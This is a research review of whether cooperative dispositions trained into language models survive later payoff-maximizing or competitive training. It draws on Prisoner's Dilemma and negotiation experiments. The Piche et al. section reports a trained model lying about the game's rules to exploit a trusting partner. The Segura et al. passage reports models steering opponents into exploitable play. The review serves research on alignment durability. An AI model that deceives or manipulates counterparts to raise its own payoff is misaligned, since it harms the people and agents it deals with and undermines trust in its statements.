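# How long trained cooperation in language models survives later self-interested or competitive training

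## What it means for a trained disposition to last

Large language models are programs that produce text, and increasingly take actions, using patterns learned from large collections of writing. Developers can train a model to cooperate even when acting selfishly would earn it more. They or their customers often then train the same model for another purpose, such as winning a game or getting a good price. This raises the questions of whether training for cooperation can undo a selfish strategy the model has already learned, and whether later training to raise the model's own score removes the cooperation.

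Both questions concern a *disposition*, meaning a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations. A model has a cooperative disposition if it keeps cooperating when the partner, the wording of the question and the stakes change. A single cooperative answer is not enough to show this. The term "disposition" implies nothing about feelings or intentions.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Experiments on cooperation usually rely on a *social dilemma*, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, but everyone does worse if all act selfishly than if all cooperate. The best known is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used the payoffs below to train a small language model. The first number in each cell is the model's payoff, and the second is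 its partner's.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Model defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the game lasts only one round, the model earns more by defecting, whatever its partner does. If the partner cooperates, the model earns 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, it earns 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. The same holds for the partner, so two players who reason this way earn 1 each, although both could have earned 3 by cooperating.

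The calculation changes if the reward also counts the partner's payoff. If the partner cooperates, cooperating produces 6 points in total and defecting produces 4. If the partner defects, the totals are 4 and 2. A model rewarded for the joint total should therefore always cooperate, while a model rewarded for its own score should always defect in a single round. The first is a simple case of *prosocial training*, whose target includes the other party's payoff or a norm such as not defecting against a cooperator. The second is a simple case of *payoff-maximizing training*, whose target is the model's own score.

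In the *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, the same two players play repeatedly, and each can respond to the other's earlier moves. A classic strategy is *Tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds against Tit-for-tat, a player that always cooperates scores 30 points. One that always defects scores 4 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 13. A purely selfish player therefore has good reason to cooperate in every round but the last. Cooperating nine times and then defecting scores 31, because the partner has no later move with which to retaliate.

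The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry explains why players who both know which round is the last would defect throughout the game. Both will defect in the last round. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument depends on strong assumptions about what each player knows of the other's rationality, and people in long games of fixed length mostly don't defect until the final few rounds. The argument also fails when the game always has some chance of continuing. Repetition can then favour cooperation, provided that the partner reciprocates and further rounds are likely enough.

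### Why one kind of training follows another

Developers train a language model in several rounds before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups these rounds into pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the model acquires broad knowledge from huge amounts of text and other data. The result is a *base model*, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions or preferences. Post-training includes *supervised fine-tuning*, in which developers train the model further on examples of the answers they want, and *reinforcement learning*, which makes the model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high reward. The reward may reflect human preferences or an automatic check that code runs or a sum is correct.

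These stages do not always come in that order. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes how a university institute in Abu Dhabi built six open models, with each stage starting from the checkpoint (the saved weights) that the previous one produced. The team pretrained the largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text), then trained it on another 1.9 trillion from more carefully chosen material. Next, it used reinforcement learning to train five specialist copies, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, merged them into one model, and finished with supervised fine-tuning. For the smallest model, the team alternated between rewards for mathematics and for coding.

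People other than a model's developer can continue training it after release. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide describes a service that lets customers write a grader, a program that scores each answer, and then adjusts the model's weights to favour high-scoring answers. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform, and active customers can create new jobs only until 6 January 2027, according to its *Deprecations* page. Developers can still fine-tune models elsewhere, for example by writing a simple Python script for Tinker, a service from the company Thinking Machines (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Anyone who downloads an open model such as K2-Horizon can also train it further.

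These stages all act on the behaviour of one model, but each has its own target. For example, a developer might train a model to share gains fairly, and a retailer might later fine-tune it as a purchasing agent with a grader that scores only the price obtained. The retailer may not want an unfair agent, but the grader does not reward fairness, and training reinforces harder bargaining wherever it lowers the price.

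Some of the experiments use *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's existing weights and trains small additional matrices. Tennant and colleagues trained about 5% as many parameters as the original model contains. Small matrices can still change behaviour a great deal. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* reports that in reinforcement learning LoRA performs as well as training all the weights, even when the added matrices are very small.

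The other is the *KL penalty*. Instead of the reward *r* alone, the model trains on *r* − *βD*, where *D* (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far its output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, and *β* sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Developers use the penalty mainly to keep a model from losing other abilities, such as writing coherent text, while it trains on a reward. Because the penalty keeps the model close to the reference, it protects cooperation only if the reference is cooperative.

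### The two training orders

An experimenter can train a model to be selfish and then prosocial, or the reverse. Tennant and colleagues trained for selfishness first, switching from game payoffs to a moral reward halfway through training. This order tests whether a moral reward can change a model that has learned to defect, but not whether the resulting cooperation would last if training returned to game payoffs.

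If a model cooperates after selfish training followed by prosocial training, the prosocial training may be strong, but the model could equally be following whatever reward it was last trained on. In that case, a return to payoff training would remove the cooperation just as quickly. If the model already leaned towards cooperation before the selfish phase, the prosocial reward may only have restored an older habit, and a short selfish phase would have left little to undo. The order of training also matters because a reward for the joint total discourages defection against any partner, while a reward for the model's own score discourages cooperation only against some partners. Against Tit-for-tat in a long game, selfish training might leave cooperation in place because it raises the model's own score.

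One formal model treats selfish training followed by moral training the same way as the reverse order. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, describe an idealized learner that chooses between completing a task and obeying a rule by counting how often its environment has rewarded each. Undoing a given number of exposures of either kind takes about the same number of the other. In this model, if a selfish habit is easy to remove, equally brief moral training would be easy to remove too. Brennan and colleagues do not claim that the same mechanism governs deployed language models, so the prosocial-then-selfish order needs its own experiments.

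### How to measure durability

A hypothetical example, with made-up figures, helps distinguish the measures. Suppose a model cooperates in 95% of rounds after prosocial training. Its owner then trains it to maximize its own score, and cooperation falls to 40%.

The simplest measure is how far behaviour moves, which here is 55 percentage points, from 95% to 40%. To judge how much of the training survived, one also needs the rate before the prosocial phase. If the model began at 30%, prosocial training added 65 points and later training removed 55 of them, leaving about 15% of the gain. If it began at 80%, later training removed the whole 15-point gain and another 40 points.

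Another measure is how much later training it takes to produce the change. *Reversal* is the point at which a model chooses the opposite of its trained action at least half the time. The invented model, which now defects in 60% of rounds, has passed that point, but the experimenter can find out when only by testing checkpoints saved during training. Amounts of training are hard to compare across experiments because some researchers count examples and others count episodes or tokens. The scales also differ greatly. A full run against a Tit-for-tat partner in Tennant and colleagues' experiment lasted 5,000 rounds of the game, each answered with a single short move, while the final supervised fine-tuning of the largest *K2-Horizon* model used 330 billion tokens. Cooperation that lasts through a small experiment has therefore not been tested against anything like the later training of a commercial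 model.

Because reversal is also a late warning, Brennan and colleagues define a separate *first violation time*, which is when an evaluator who checks one randomly chosen decision at each exposure first finds a breach of the rule. In their model, this tends to come well before reversal when the earlier training was deep, since a small share of bad decisions is enough to produce a breach. The measure suits a disposition that starts close to perfect. The invented model defected in one round out of twenty even before its later training, so an observer would more likely than not have seen a defection within 14 rounds. With a hundred copies playing at once, the first round would almost certainly contain one. For such a model, a rise above the old defection rate is more informative than the first defection.

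A change in one game may not carry over to other situations. The invented model could defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and still divide money fairly in a bargaining task, which would mean it had learned something about one game and kept much of its wider disposition. Tennant and colleagues tested their models for transfer on four other two-player games, with new labels for the moves. Ordinary capability tests can't replace this kind of check because they can miss the loss of a trained behaviour. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that later supervised fine-tuning on benign data can erase such a behaviour while leaving the model's capabilities intact.

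Finally, one can retrain the model to cooperate and see whether the old behaviour returns faster than it was first learned. Suppose prosocial training originally needed 1,000 updates to reach 95%, but only 200 after the selfish phase. The model had stopped choosing to cooperate, but it retained something that made cooperation easier to relearn. This is plausible because a model's behaviour can change while an earlier change to its weights remains. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examines models whose weights researchers had edited to make them refuse less or answer more briefly, and measures separately whether the behaviour and the edit survive further training. Its subtitle describes the result as "behavioural recovery without weight-edit reversal", meaning that models can return towards their old behaviour with the edit still in place. Because the finding concerns refusals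 and brevity, it gives a reason to run the retraining test for cooperation but doesn't predict the result.

All five measures depend on how directly the later training opposes the disposition. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* notes that training unrelated to a behaviour would put no pressure on it and so would not test its resilience. In that study, about 0.1% of the training examples opposed the reduction in refusals. If a model is still cooperative after training on programming, the reason may be that nothing in that training favoured defection.

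### When the partner has changed and the model has not

Cooperation can also fall because of the partner. Many cooperators are conditional, meaning they cooperate with partners who cooperate and defect against those who do not. When such a player defects against a selfish partner, it is still following its disposition. Defecting is also the sensible reply to a constant defector, since it earns 1 in the payoff table and cooperating earns 0.

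A model's cooperation rate can fall without any change to its weights. Suppose a model cooperates 95% of the time after its partner cooperates and 5% of the time after its partner defects. Its overall rate is 95% with a partner that always cooperates, but 40% with a partner that cooperates at random in 39% of rounds. A different model that later training has made unresponsive to its partner's moves could also cooperate 40% of the time.

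| Invented model | Cooperates after partner cooperated | Cooperates after partner defected | Overall, if partner cooperates in 39% of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged conditional cooperator | 95% | 5% | 40% |
| Model that has lost the disposition | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Tennant and colleagues report each of their model's moves together with the partner's previous move. If the model cooperates less after its partner cooperates, that is evidence that it has lost the trained disposition. If it cooperates less only after its partner defects, it may have gone from cooperating with everyone to cooperating conditionally. That is a real change in disposition, but the model may still be a good partner to those who reciprocate.

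Separating the cases requires rounds with both cooperating and defecting partners. If the partner in later training always defects, the training record doesn't show how the model would treat a cooperator. Tennant and colleagues dealt with this at the test stage by pairing every model with an opponent that moved at random, so each model had to respond to both cooperation and defection. Using the same opponent before and after later training would also rule out the partner as the cause of any change.

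## Prosocial training after a model has learned to be selfish

The staged experiment by Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) is the most direct evidence that prosocial training can undo a selfish strategy. It used Gemma2-2b-it, an open Google model with about two billion parameters. Training with a moral reward undid the model's selfish strategy, though not completely. The implications for durability depend on what the model had learned in the selfish phase and what the moral rewards could teach it.

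### How the experiment worked

Each prompt contained the payoff table and both players' moves from the previous round. It did not mention the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation or defection. Tennant and colleagues called the moves action1 (cooperate) and action2 (defect) so that the model could not rely on what it had read about the game. They asked the model which action would achieve the highest score and told it not to explain its reasoning, so its whole answer was two tokens long.

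Training lasted 1,000 episodes. Each began with a randomly generated "previous round", then the model played five rounds against Tit-for-tat, or three against a second language model that was learning at the same time. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusted the model, using LoRA matrices of rank 64. The model lost 6 points for any answer other than the two permitted moves. In the staged runs, the reward changed from the game payoff to a moral reward at episode 500, so each half of a run against Tit-for-tat contained 2,500 rounds. Tennant and colleagues repeated every condition with five random seeds.

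They used two moral rewards. The *deontological* reward, named after the branch of ethics concerned with duties, subtracts 3 points when the model defects against a partner who has just cooperated, and is otherwise zero. The *utilitarian* reward is the sum of both players' payoffs in the current round. The table has two deontological columns because the deontological reward depends on the partner's previous move, while the other two rewards depend on its current move.

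| Model's move | Partner's move | Game reward | Utilitarian reward | Deontological, if partner cooperated last round | Deontological, if partner defected last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 2 | −3 | 0 |

Whatever the partner does, defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating under the game reward, and cooperating earns 2 points more than defecting under the utilitarian reward. Under the deontological reward, cooperating earns 3 points more than defecting after the partner has cooperated, and the two actions earn the same after the partner has defected. These margins show which action each reward encourages, but they are a poor guide to how strongly it does so, because the training procedure rescaled and normalized the rewards.

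### What the selfish phase taught

A far-sighted selfish player cooperates with Tit-for-tat for most of a long game. Gemma learned to defect instead, probably because the training scored each answer only on its own round.

The reward formulas contain only the current round's payoffs. The software library that Tennant and colleagues used works the same way by default. The documentation for an earlier version, Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, describes a single score for each pair of prompt and answer. Each round was a separate prompt, so unless Tennant and colleagues changed that default, the model got no credit in round one for encouraging cooperation in round two. Under this scoring, defection is the best reply even to Tit-for-tat, as it is in a one-round game.

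If Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round of a five-round episode, constant defection against it earns 8 points, while constant cooperation earns 15. Tennant and colleagues describe the learned defection as a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium in a single round, but constant defection against Tit-for-tat in a longer game is not.

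The moral phase therefore had to remove a short-sighted habit that was lowering the model's score. A more skilful selfish strategy might be harder to correct. For example, a model that cooperated until the final round and then defected would breach the deontological norm only once per game, so most training rounds would contain no breach to correct.

### What the moral rewards could teach a defector

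The deontological reward gives no signal after the partner has defected, because the model then receives zero whichever move it makes. This matters for a model that already defects against Tit-for-tat, which copies every defection. In one long game, the model would soon see only defection from its partner and would learn almost nothing from the moral phase. The penalty could apply again only after the model happened to cooperate.

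The random start of each episode avoids this problem. Suppose each player's move in the invented previous round is equally likely to be cooperation or defection, and Tit-for-tat responds to it as if it had happened. A model that always defects can incur the penalty in the first round if the prompt shows that its partner cooperated. It can incur it in the second if the prompt showed that the model cooperated, because Tit-for-tat copies that move in the first round. From the third round on, Tit-for-tat is copying real defections, so the penalty no longer applies. On average, the model incurs it in one round out of five. Once the model starts to answer cooperation with cooperation, the share of rounds that carry a signal rises to half. For two learning models that both defect, the starting share is one round in six.

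A developer correcting a selfish agent with records of its real interactions could not count on such resets. If the agent's partners had already stopped cooperating with it, a norm about how to treat cooperators would rarely apply.

The utilitarian reward differs between the two moves in every state, but the model has to try cooperating to discover this. A constant defector earns 2 points a round against Tit-for-tat and never learns that cooperating would have earned 4, then 6 once the partner responded. The deontological penalty, where it applies, falls on the move the model is already making. This may partly explain why the switch to the utilitarian reward went less smoothly. The model's moral reward varied widely in those runs, which Tennant and colleagues attribute to the slower convergence of utilitarian training in general.

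The KL penalty, which had a starting strength of 0.2, may also have contributed to the unlearning. According to Hugging Face, the reference model is usually the model before fine-tuning. If that was the case here, the penalty pulled Gemma back towards its original behaviour throughout the second half, including in rounds where the deontological reward gave no signal. A second phase with the KL penalty but no moral reward would show how much the penalty contributed.

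### How much of the selfish strategy went away

Tennant and colleagues found that with either moral reward, the model unlearned the selfish strategy "to some extent" in the second half of training. The same happened when two models trained against each other. Cooperation did not reach the level of the runs that had used a moral reward from the start. The paper reports these results in graphs and words, without percentages, so readers cannot calculate what share of the lost cooperation came back.

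The paper attributes the shortfall to the staged models having only 500 episodes of moral training, against 1,000 for the others. This is reasonable, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of shorter moral training from any lasting effect of the selfish training. A fairer test would compare the staged model at episode 1,000 with a purely moral model at episode 500, when both have had 500 episodes of moral training. If the staged model still cooperated less, that would indicate that the selfish training had a lasting effect.

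The difference mostly disappeared at test, when Tennant and colleagues had each model play ten episodes of five rounds against an opponent that moved at random. The staged models played similarly to those trained only on moral rewards. The change of opponent may be one reason. Tit-for-tat defects after the model does, and a model that defects in return can get caught in a run of retaliation. A random opponent does not react to the model's moves, so a model that occasionally defects looks more cooperative against it.

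"Similarly" also needs qualification. Tennant and colleagues measured *moral regret*, the gap between the highest moral reward a model could have earned in a game and what it did earn. They found larger regret in models with any training other than a purely deontological or purely utilitarian reward, including the staged models, and attributed it to less cooperative strategies. In an appendix, they report that the model trained first on the game payoff and then on the deontological reward still tended to answer defection with defection. This could be a remnant of the selfish phase, but retaliation alone is weak evidence of that, because the purely deontological models also mostly defected after a defection at test, and their reward never discouraged it.

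Tennant and colleagues explain in a note that by "unlearning" the selfish strategy they mean changing what the model prioritizes, and they do not claim to have deleted anything. On this reading, Gemma could still play selfishly but had learned to prefer another strategy. This leaves open whether the selfish strategy would return quickly under a selfish reward.

In a blog post about the work, Tennant and colleagues suggest that developers could use the method to change misaligned agents if they have access to the weights. The experiment supports this for a habit learned over 2,500 rounds of one game. A model that had become selfish through months of varied commercial use would be much harder to change, and the retraining might not work in every setting, just as some fixes for other unsafe behaviour hold only in chat-like prompts.

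### Whether the model learned cooperation or a label

The models always answered with one of two labels, so they could have learned to prefer a label without learning anything about cooperation. Tennant and colleagues tested for this in several ways. Renaming the moves action3 (cooperate) and action4 (defect) at test time didn't change the models' behaviour, but keeping the original labels and swapping their meanings, so that action1 meant defect, did. They concluded that training had fixed the labels' meanings so firmly that the models couldn't reason with the meanings swapped.

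In the test with new labels, the cooperative move again had the lower number, which makes the result less reassuring. Tennant and colleagues found further reason for doubt when they gave the models prompts that offered action3 and action4 with no payoff table. The models tended to choose in the same pattern as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, especially if the prompt mentioned a game or another agent's last move. Without payoffs, neither action is the cooperative choice. A model that copies the other agent's last move might reasonably do so with any pair of labels, but a general preference for action3 would suggest that the model had learned to choose by number.

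There is also evidence that the models responded to more than a label. The deontological models treated cooperators and defectors differently, and they almost never broke the norm in four other games with different payoffs. The utilitarian models, by contrast, cooperated whatever the partner did, even in a game where the joint total was highest if both players chose the move labelled as defection. They had apparently learned to cooperate rather than to maximize the joint total they were rewarded for.

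If the selfish phase taught Gemma to favour action2 and the moral phase taught it to favour action1, the unlearning experiment shows that 500 episodes are enough to flip a simple preference. Such a preference would probably flip back just as easily. In their slides, Tennant and colleagues propose training on a wider range of prompts and games, which would make a habit tied to particular labels less useful.

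### Fine-tuning a model that began uncooperative

A second study, *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), started with a model that cooperated poorly even though it had not been deliberately trained to be selfish. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-14B, an open model about seven times the size of Gemma2-2b-it. They chose Qwen3-14B because it had the lowest average score of seven models in the Red-Black Game, a team version of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma.

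In this game, two teams of five agents play ten rounds. In each round, each team's members speak in turn and then vote on whether to cooperate (black) or defect (red). Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Points are multiplied by 3 in round 5, by 5 in round 8 and by 10 in round 10, so the temptation to defect grows towards the end. The highest possible joint score is 150.

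Qwen3-14B averaged 25 points across five versions of the game, while the best model, Kimi-K2, averaged 127. Qwen3-14B was more erratic than selfish, scoring −120 when the story was about climate policy and 138 when it was about sharing vaccines. Its average implies that it scored a perfect 150 in the plain version with no story. The fine-tuning may therefore have worked partly by extending to every setting a behaviour the model already showed in a few.

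Kimi-K2 wrote the roughly 300,000 training examples, which came from 10,000 games. In each example, the speaker argued for cooperation on the grounds of collective welfare, even after the other team had exploited the speaker's own. Hsing and colleagues filtered out examples containing retaliatory reasoning, so the training encouraged unconditional cooperation and discouraged tit-for-tat.

Hsing and colleagues report that cooperation rose from 24.8% in a team of five unmodified agents to 62.2% when one trained agent joined four unmodified ones. These figures are the share of rounds in which the whole team voted to cooperate, in versions of the game that the training had not used. The rise came largely from persuasion, since cooperation was only 38% when the trained agent could state its vote but not argue for it.

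A team made up entirely of trained agents cooperated in 95.6% of rounds, which is a better guide to the trained model's own disposition. A team fine-tuned in the same way on general reasoning examples cooperated in 31%, so the difference came from the content of the examples. According to a note in the appendix, the opponent in the main experiments always defected. A team facing such an opponent loses 6 points by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so the trained agents kept cooperating even though defecting would have lost them fewer points.

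Hsing and colleagues also placed the trained model, without further training, in Sugarscape, a simulated world in which agents need both sugar and spice to survive and mostly have to trade for one of them. All the agents received a prompt telling them to exploit others. The trained agents completed 91.5% of their trades and the unmodified ones 21.6%. The cooperative disposition evidently withstood the prompt, but cooperation was also in the agents' own interest because trading kept them alive. In the trained population, 85% survived to old age, against 13% in the unmodified one. Hsing and colleagues see signs of a deeper change in how the agents rated themselves on a scale from selfishness (−1) to altruism (1), but the rating moved by only 0.046 from a starting point of −0.8.

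Hsing and colleagues also tested whether cooperation would persist without the trained agents, by replacing them with unmodified ones after teams had settled into cooperation. Cooperation fell from 92.6% to 64.3% in teams that had contained one trained agent, and from 100% to 82.5% in teams that had contained three. The remaining agents had never been trained to cooperate, and their prompts still contained the record of earlier rounds. The test therefore shows a group's pattern of play persisting within one game, which is little evidence of whether a disposition stored in a model's weights would outlast more training.

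The same method also worked in the opposite direction. When Hsing and colleagues trained another agent on arguments for defection and put it among unmodified copies of Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, cooperation dropped from 62% to 13%. Supervised fine-tuning can evidently instil either disposition, but no single model went through both kinds of training, so these results don't show how well either disposition would survive later training toward the other.

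### A return to payoff training

Neither study trained its model for payoffs again after it had become cooperative. For Gemma, this would have taken a third phase with the game reward restored, perhaps 500 more episodes on one graphics processor. For Qwen, it would have meant rewarding the trained agents only for their own team's points. Retraining would also test the idea that unlearning is a change of priorities, because researchers could see whether the model relearned defection faster than it first learned it.

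The reward table gives some reason to expect Gemma's cooperation to fall. When each round is scored separately, defecting earns more game reward in every state, whereas cooperating earns more deontological reward only after the partner has cooperated. Payoff training would produce a signal without random restarts. It might still start slowly, because a model that almost never defects would rarely receive the higher reward for defecting.

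Tennant and colleagues also applied both pressures at once, rewarding the model with the game payoff minus the deontological penalty. After a partner has cooperated, the 3-point penalty outweighs the 1-point gain from defecting, so cooperating is better by 2 points. After a partner has defected, defecting is better by 1 point. The model learned to avoid defecting against cooperators, but it cooperated in only about half of all rounds. A norm can therefore hold under payoff training as long as the penalty stays in the reward. This condition doesn't test whether the norm would hold after the penalty is removed. The nearest evidence on that comes from payoff training of models that were cooperative to begin with.

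## Payoff-maximizing and competitive training of models that start out cooperative

Some language models cooperate in social dilemmas without being trained on such games. Researchers have trained such models to increase their own payoff or to win over an audience. In most of these experiments, the models became more selfish or less honest, sometimes after very little training. The implications for how long cooperation lasts depend on how much each model cooperated before this training, and some cooperated little.

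### Self-play in three games

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues ran the broadest of these experiments in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025). They trained open Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 4 to 8 billion parameters by self-play, in which a model plays against a copy of itself. Each game lasted ten rounds, and the reward was the model's own payoff.

Their Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma has the same payoffs as Tennant and colleagues' version, except that a lone defector earns 5 points instead of 4. In the prompt, they labeled the moves A and B and did not name the game.

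The other two games are negotiations. In Split No-Comm, the players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points to a player, and both players can see all the values. Each player claims a number of every item, and if the claims exceed the supply, the game divides the item in proportion to them. Trust-and-Split has only coins, worth 10 points each to one player and 1 each to the other. The players' rock-paper-scissors hands determine who gets the higher value. Each player sees only their own hand, but sends one message before claiming. In both negotiations, the players earn most in total if each item goes to whoever values it more, but either can gain in a single round by claiming everything.

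The training method, multi-agent GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each game with similar games. For every round *t*, it adds up the model's own rewards from that round to the end, with later rewards counting for less:

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *γr*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, *γ* was 0.9. The *advantage* of what the model wrote in a round is its *G*ₜ minus the average *G*ₜ of the other games in its group. Training makes those words more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. For example, if four games have returns of 12, 9, 8 and 7 from the same round onwards, the game with 12 has an advantage of 4, because the other three average 8.

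Standard GRPO forms a group by sampling several answers to one prompt. In a ten-round game, each prompt contains the whole conversation so far, so sampling new answers at every turn would take too much computation. Piche and colleagues instead played whole games several times from the same random seed. Every game in a group then has the same item values or hands, so a high return reflects the players' choices rather than a lucky deal.

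Because the return includes later rounds, this method can reward a model for keeping its partner cooperative. The reward in Tennant and colleagues' experiment apparently could not, since it scored each move only on its own round. Even with later rounds counted, the models learned to defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting once against a cooperating partner gains 2 points. If the partner retaliates in the next round while the model cooperates again, the model earns 0 instead of 3, losing 2.7 points after discounting. Defection therefore earns more unless the partner is at least 74 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. Few untrained models may respond that strongly to A and B. As one copy starts to defect regardless of earlier moves, the other has even less to gain from cooperating.

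In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model's payoff began above the mutual-defection level and drifted down to it. In the negotiations, the Llama and Gemma models started with low payoffs and moved directly to greedy play. The Qwen models' payoffs rose above the greedy level for a while and then fell back. In Split No-Comm, the models learned to claim as much as possible of every item, even those they valued less. The table compares average points per player per round with the results of three training runs for each game.

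| Game | Both cooperate | Both greedy | After training on own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Split No-Comm | 127.5 | 82.5 | 83.5 |
| Trust-and-Split | 50 | 27.5 | 29.0 |

In the runs in the last column, the model played against an earlier version of itself in about half its games. Piche and colleagues added these older opponents to keep the model from learning a strategy that works only against its latest copy. Adding them did not by itself help preserve cooperation.

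Piche and colleagues used the same method to train Qwen2.5-7B on two different rewards. The model averaged 49.9 points in Trust-and-Split, almost the maximum, when trained on the sum of both players' payoffs, and 27.5 when trained on only its own. This shows that the lower score was due to the reward rather than to reinforcement learning or self-play itself.

In Trust-and-Split, the models trained on their own payoff told each other the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins. Their honesty may have lasted because nothing in the training opposed it. Lying earns no more than telling the truth if both players claim everything regardless of the messages.

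### How cooperative the models were to begin with

Piche and colleagues describe their models as having cooperative priors, but a starting payoff above 1 is weak evidence of this. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who choose A or B at random each earn an average of 2.25 points per round, because all four outcomes are equally likely. A model that simply prefers the letter A would look even more cooperative. The experiment clearly shows that payoff training leads to defection, but it is less clear how strongly the models were disposed to cooperate beforehand.

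The negotiations add little evidence on this point. The Llama and Gemma models had no high payoffs to lose. The Qwen models reached high payoffs during the payoff training, perhaps because they learned to make sensible claims before they learned to make greedy ones. Their high payoffs therefore came from a short-lived stage of learning rather than from a habit they already had and then lost.

The KL penalty, which keeps a model near its original behaviour, also gave any inherited cooperation little protection. Piche and colleagues list it as zero for the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.001 for the negotiations. They trained LoRA matrices of rank 32 rather than all the weights. A run on one H100 graphics processor took about six hours for the Prisoner's Dilemma, 12 for Split No-Comm and 48 for Trust-and-Split.

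### Training against a partner that keeps cooperating

In self-play, the partner becomes greedy at the same pace as the model. Piche and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B in Trust-and-Split against models whose weights stayed fixed. Against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI set to low reasoning effort, Qwen began to exploit its partner after about 150 training steps, and the gap between their payoffs kept widening. They ran this experiment only once because access to GPT-5 nano was slow and costly. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, also at low effort, Qwen began to exploit its partner after about 50 steps, on average over three runs.

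The trained model sometimes won by lying about the rules. In one type of exchange, it held scissors and its partner, GPT-OSS-120B, held rock. The model claimed that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that its partner should ask for fewer. The partner accepted this. Lying worked because the partner was fixed and kept believing the messages, whereas a partner in self-play could learn to ignore them. Training with the same own-payoff reward can therefore produce either a blunt but honest negotiator or a deceptive one, depending on the partner.

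A partner that is still learning can also be manipulated. Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained language models to influence how their opponents learn. The models steered opponents towards exploitable play in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, but they improved joint results in games with less conflict, such as the Stag Hunt, where each player does best by cooperating if the other does too. A model trained to maximize its payoff could therefore become less cooperative because another party has found a way to profit from its learning.

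### Whether selfishness spreads beyond the game

In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its own payoff in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect, as one would expect if the opponent kept cooperating.

They then gave the model three tests that were not part of its training. In the Dictator Game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Social Value Orientation measures how much weight someone gives to another person's payoff when choosing how to divide a reward. In the Narcissistic Admiration and Rivalry Questionnaire, people rate how much they agree with statements about their own superiority and about competing with others. After the training, the model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than before. Jiao and colleagues' abstract does not give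 the size of the change.

The Dictator Game is the most informative of the three about whether trained cooperation lasts. The recipient cannot retaliate, so keeping more money is not a strategic response to what the recipient might do. A habit of choosing the label for defection could not explain keeping more money either, unless the same label appeared in the new task. The questionnaire is weaker evidence because it records how a model describes itself, and a model might give more boastful answers without treating anyone worse.

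If this result holds widely, inherited cooperation is easier to lose than the self-play experiment suggests. A company that trains a model to bargain hard in one narrow setting might make it less generous elsewhere. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar spread from narrow training on other kinds of bad behaviour. A useful comparison would be a model trained for equally long on the joint payoff. If it also became more selfish, some of the shift would come from intensive training on a game rather than from the selfish reward.

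### Four hundred examples of a payoff maximizer's choices

In reinforcement learning, a model has to discover that defection earns a higher payoff. Supervised fine-tuning can skip this step by showing the model what a selfish player would do. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the ordinary GPT-4o twice, separately, using only 400 examples to produce a payoff maximizer and another 400 to produce a moral type.

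All the examples came from a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. The payoffs differed from one example to the next. A player could be in either role, so a strategy specified what to do when moving first, after the other player cooperates, and after the other player defects. A program calculated the best strategy, and each example showed the reasoning step by step.

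The payoff maximizer was trained to maximize its own expected payoff, using fixed estimates from an experiment with people that 28% of opponents would cooperate in response to cooperation and 11% in response to defection. In one example, each player got 81 if both cooperated and 38 if both defected, while a lone defector got 90 and its partner got 34. Cooperating first had an expected value of 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16, while defecting first had an expected value of 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72. The selfish choice was therefore to cooperate as first mover and always defect as second mover.

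The moral type's target gave equal weight to its own expected payoff and to what it would earn if its opponent used the same strategy:

*u* = ½ × (payoff against the expected opponent) + ½ × (payoff if both follow my strategy)

The second term stands for the Kantian idea of acting only on rules that one could want everyone to follow.

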